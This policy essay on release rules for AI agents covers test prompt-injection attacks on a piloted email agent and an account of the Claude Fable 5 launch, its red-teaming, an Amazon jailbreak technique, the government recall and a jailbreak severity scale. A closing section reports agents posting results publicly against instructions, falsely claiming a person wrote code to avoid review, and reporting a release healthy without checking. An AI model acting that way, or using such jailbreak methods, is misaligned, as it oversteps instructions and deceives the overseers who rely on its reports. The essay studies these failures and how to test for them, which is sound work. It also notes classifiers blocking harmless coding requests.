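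The schedule takes four months, but OpenAI's recent models came out 56 to 77 days apart, and switching to a new model would restart the count. The developer could keep the old model until the pilot ends, or accept a higher limit and depend more on permissions and monitoring. It can't honestly add up clean months from three different models as if they came from one.

A developer can also game a pilot by restarting it until it has a clean month. An agent that fails on average once in 50,000 tasks has a 5% chance of a clean month, but a 14% chance of at least one clean month in three attempts. The developer should therefore publish every attempt and restart only after testing a fix. The developer also has to detect incidents reliably. If monitoring misses half of them, the highest failure rate consistent with a clean month doubles.

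A bigger problem is that attackers may not have targeted the agent yet. If 1 task in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, the first month includes only about 15 such attacks. An agent that gave in to 18% of attacks would still have a 5% chance of resisting all 15. If attackers became ten times as active after the full launch, the agent would face 5,000 attacks a day, and about 900 would succeed. If the pilot included no attacks, a clean result would show only that the agent handles ordinary email safely.

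With the users' consent, the developer could fix part of this by sending each pilot user ten harmless test attacks during the month, such as emails that try to make the agent forward a dummy file. If all 10,000 attacks were independent and failed, the success rate would be below about 1 in 3,300, which allows one compromise a week at 500 attacks a day. The limit would be much weaker if the emails reused a few techniques, so the developer should try new techniques instead of sending more copies.

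In month 2, these test attacks would also show how often users approve a harmful email when the agent asks them to confirm it. If many do, confirmation is a weak safeguard, and the developer should limit the agent to emailing people the user already writes to.

The written rule for this agent could then be short:

1. Before the pilot, skilled testers spend at least 48 days on the agent. A team that is new to the product spends the last 100 hours and finds no way to steal private data.
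2. On ordinary tasks, the agent oversteps its instructions no more often than the version before it or a fixed earlier version.
3. The number of users grows tenfold only after a clean month that includes test attacks using new techniques.
4. Any confirmed data theft suspends the permission involved within an hour, and the count restarts after the fix.
5. Someone who isn't responsible for the launch date decides whether the agent has met these conditions, and publishes the results.

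The numbers are open to dispute. A developer with a less sensitive product could reasonably choose 50 hours instead of 100, and one that handled medical records might not accept even one incident a day. But outsiders could check whether the developer had followed the rule, which they can't do with a promise to reduce risk "sufficiently".

Before month 1, the developer should also practise withdrawing the agent, including how it will tell customers and what they will use instead. It may have to withdraw the agent for reasons its own rule didn't anticipate, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.

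## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was released

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, after what it described as thousands of hours of red teaming. Three days later it withdrew the model because of a US government order, then brought it back on July 1. The order followed one finding, which Anthropic considered minor and the government considered a threat to national security.

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners who defend important software. In Anthropic's simplified test without safeguards, this model wrote a full working exploit for Firefox in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 adds classifiers that detect requests related to cyberattacks and, in most products, pass them to Opus 4.8. The red team's main job was to test how hard it was to bypass the classifiers and use the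 stronger model.

### The hours claimed before launch

Anthropic's launch post says that an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. On the day of the withdrawal, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gave a larger figure of "thousands of hours in total" for red teaming of the safeguards by the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and internal teams. Press accounts sometimes conflate the two figures. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, for example, mentions internal testing and the bounty together, then gives the 1,000 hours as if they covered both.

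The 1,000 hours look less impressive given the details in the system card. Anthropic counted about 100,000 attempts and estimated that they took "on the order of" 1,000 hours, or about 36 seconds each. The participants were also attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. A separate private bounty on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions. At the same pace, those would have taken about 20 hours, although a submission may have taken longer than an attempt.

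| Testers | Target | Stated effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on single tasks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No success |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Harmful answers, then some multi-step attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack; about five on another | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
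| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | Inconsistent blocking, but no task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 |

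The efforts in the table with a stated time add up to about 1,100 hours, if a day means eight hours of one person's work, and nearly all of that comes from the bounty. The rest of the "thousands" must come from the other testers, the government and Anthropic's staff. That is plausible, because a dozen people working full time for a month would add nearly 2,000 hours, and Anthropic says it doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards in the month before launch. But neither the launch post nor the card's section on this testing includes the "thousands" figure, and Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown.

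By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours is still consistent with similar testers finding one as often as every 333 hours on average. A hundred people with the same skills would reach 400 hours if they spent four hours each, and Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The bounty's rules also made success less likely. Participants had no programming interface for automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after the classifiers blocked it. Anthropic's own automated attacker could rewind, as a real attacker could. Anthropic says in the card that these limits reduce its confidence in the results, but the launch post gives only the headline figure.

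The launch post also says that Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on complex, realistic tasks "on our production system". This is consistent with Trajectory Labs' Firefox exploit only because the testers used Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards. If the bounty's 1,000 hours count even though Opus 4.8 stood in for Fable, the Firefox exploit should count as well.

### What UK AISI found in less than three days

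UK AISI tested the final version of the cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, its red teamers had a jailbreak that got answers to individual questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack with tools. They could not reliably get it to finish a long task, and they were still testing when Anthropic released the model.

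This was not yet a universal jailbreak, but UK AISI had found one in every system it had tested before, and it was adapting its attack to longer tasks. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes Xander Davies, the leader of UK AISI's red team, who wrote on launch day that the institute had made "substantial progress" towards one.

The unnamed partner had tried 30 public jailbreaks and got no answers to harmful single requests. UK AISI developed a new jailbreak and got some answers to such requests within hours.

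Anthropic had something close to a sufficiency criterion, since it expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". They held for as long as UK AISI tested them if only a universal jailbreak counts as a failure, but failed in under three days if a few steps of a real attack are enough. UK AISI warned against using the times it recorded to rank Fable 5 against other models, because the testing window was compressed and its staff had to adapt their methods to long agent tasks. Testing for 20 business days, the example in the EU Code, might have settled before launch whether the classifiers met Anthropic's standard.

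### Three days on sale

People began claiming to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 almost immediately after its release. Kovacs reports that Anthropic examined one researcher's examples and concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources.

Amazon's report had much greater consequences. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday, June 11, to share a report on how its researchers had jailbroken the model. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. SiliconANGLE, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary that the researchers had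 obtained "information that could be used in cyberattacks".

The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat. Both accounts could be accurate if the earlier conversations also lacked specifics.

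The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls, which restrict who may receive sensitive technology, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

### How serious was the finding?

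*The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Katie Moussouris, gives the most detailed public account of Amazon's report. Moussouris runs a security company, helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty, and says she appears to be the only outside expert to have read the report, which Anthropic shared with her. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

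Moussouris calls this routine defensive work. Programmers need to find a flaw, fix it and check the fix, and she argues that removing a model's ability to help with this would make it worse at defence. Other security experts told CyberScoop that the research hadn't shown anyone accessing the dangerous new capabilities that worried officials. Kahn (2026) reports a slightly different emphasis from Moussouris, that the jailbreak was easy but Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it.

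Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws that Fable 5 had found. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. An attacker would therefore have gained nothing from these particular outputs that other models could not provide.

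That is good evidence about the outputs but weaker evidence about the technique. The researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted, so weaker models might be expected to find them too. The greater worry was that the technique would also work on difficult, undiscovered flaws, where the underlying model is much stronger than its competitors. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it hasn't published a test on harder code. Such a test could have compared Fable 5 with Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on flaws that only Mythos 5 usually finds.

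The government has published much less of its reasoning. Anthropic says the order contained no specific details, and Amazon told Axios that it doesn't discuss its conversations with governments. A source familiar with the government's thinking gave the clearest statement of its case, telling Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, said the White House asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to patch or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei declined.

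The complaint about Anthropic's response doesn't depend on how dangerous the finding was. An official who has just heard from Amazon and several other companies can't immediately tell a harmless bypass from the first sign of a serious one. A short pause would have given both sides time to find out which it was, but Anthropic would have had to withdraw the model from customers on evidence it had barely seen.

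Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard to everyone, and recalling any model over one narrow jailbreak, would halt nearly all new releases, since every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks. An administration official told Axios that the standard wouldn't apply to other companies' models because they did not reach the level of capability that Mythos had set. That protects most of the industry, but Anthropic's objection still applies to models above that level, because no amount of red teaming could show that a model has no narrow jailbreaks.

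### The repair and the return

Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. This partly supports Moussouris's earlier prediction that any attempt to fix the behaviour would weaken the model for defence. After the model returned, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way.

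The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, not new variations of it. CAISI's testing provides some broader evidence. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own testers thought well of safeguards that the department had judged inadequate.

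The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 came back on July 1, after a 19-day absence.

As of June 30, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. That record covers three weeks, and the public could use the model for only the first three days. FAR.AI's automated toolkit, which used known techniques, later failed to find one too. Outsiders cannot tell whether someone has found one and kept it private.

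According to Anthropic, the successor model, Fable 5.1, has similar safeguards but allows users to look for software vulnerabilities. It now permits much of what Amazon's researchers could do in June only by bypassing a safeguard.

### A scale for jailbreaks

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it argued that part of the problem was the lack of an agreed way to rate jailbreaks. It proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A few days later it published a fuller draft, which rates each jailbreak on four axes.

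| Axis | What it measures | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Speeding up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks it works on | Working across many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Working on the first or second try |
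| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Being public already |

The scores are added together to set a level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level, for example if a jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software or if no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it. This makes it harder for a developer to understate an awkward finding just before a launch.

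If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would presumably score zero. A government reviewer who gave it even one point would have to score the other three axes, and it would do badly on discoverability because newspapers had described the technique. The scale wouldn't have ended the argument in June, but it would have narrowed it to the question of what the technique lets an attacker do that other tools don't, which both sides could test.

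A jailbreak's capability gain depends on when it is assessed. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense as a measure of added harm, but it also means that a jailbreak can become less severe without anyone fixing it, because a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

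Anthropic also published a list of what the classifiers should block. It covers all requests for clearly harmful work, such as writing ransomware, and for high-risk work that professionals also do, such as developing exploits. The classifiers may allow low-risk work, including finding flaws that other models can find. For Fable 5, Anthropic blocked much of this low-risk work too, as a safety margin, and it classes a jailbreak as minor if it unlocks only work within that margin.

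The margin is a sensible precaution, but when a model refuses a request and then complies, its safeguard looks broken to outsiders, even if the developer never thought the request dangerous. Anthropic had distinguished universal from narrow jailbreaks before launch, but it published the detailed list only after the recall. By then, its definition of a minor jailbreak was hard to separate from its defence of its product.

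The draft still doesn't set a severity level at which a developer should withdraw a model or specify who does the scoring, which are the details a release rule needs most. Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. A developer and a regulator could go further and agree on responses in advance. For example, a CJS-1 finding could allow two weeks for a repair while the model stays on sale, and a CJS-4 finding could require the developer to switch the model off within an hour.

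The scale covers only cyber misuse, so the developer of the email agent would need its own version. The last three axes carry over easily to prompt injection, but the first would have to measure harm to the user instead.

### Who decided

More hours of the same testing probably wouldn't have prevented the recall. The bounty asked people to complete offensive tasks, such as exploiting a flaw or building ransomware. Repairing flawed code wasn't one of those tasks, so someone who found Amazon's technique might have had nothing worth submitting. The technique was easy to find, but nobody had agreed beforehand whether finding it mattered.

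Anthropic alone decided to release Claude Fable 5. It says the US government took part in the red teaming, and a source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch date several times without hearing an objection. But the government had no duty to reply, so its silence wasn't approval. The government then decided alone to recall the model, using a law meant for exports, after a report from a company with its own commercial interests. Neither decision followed a published standard that outsiders could check.

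Anthropic has since promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. It also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Such a process would be better than what happened in June if it specified which findings justify blocking a release and how long the developer has to respond. Early access alone wouldn't be enough, because the government already had some before this launch.

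Companies that had built products on Fable 5 had no say. SiliconANGLE quotes Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, as saying that dozens of UK hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so an email agent that could switch to Opus 4.8 would have kept working. But unless its developer had already red teamed the agent with Opus 4.8, switching would have meant releasing an untested product on a Friday night.

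### Failures that needed no attacker

The argument over Fable 5 was entirely about people trying to misuse a model. Some of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in 2026 involved no attacker. In one, a long-running internal model posted its results publicly, against instructions, because it was trying to finish its task. Jailbreak and prompt injection tests would probably have missed this behavior.

The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes similar cases from Anthropic's own use. In one, Claude tried to claim that a person had written its code, to avoid a second review. In another, it reported that a new software release was healthy without checking properly. Ordinary test tasks with obstacles could expose this behaviour before launch if testers compare the agent's report with the log of its actions. OpenAI and Anthropic both found such failures by using their agents for real work, so developers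 should set aside time for supervised internal use before launch.
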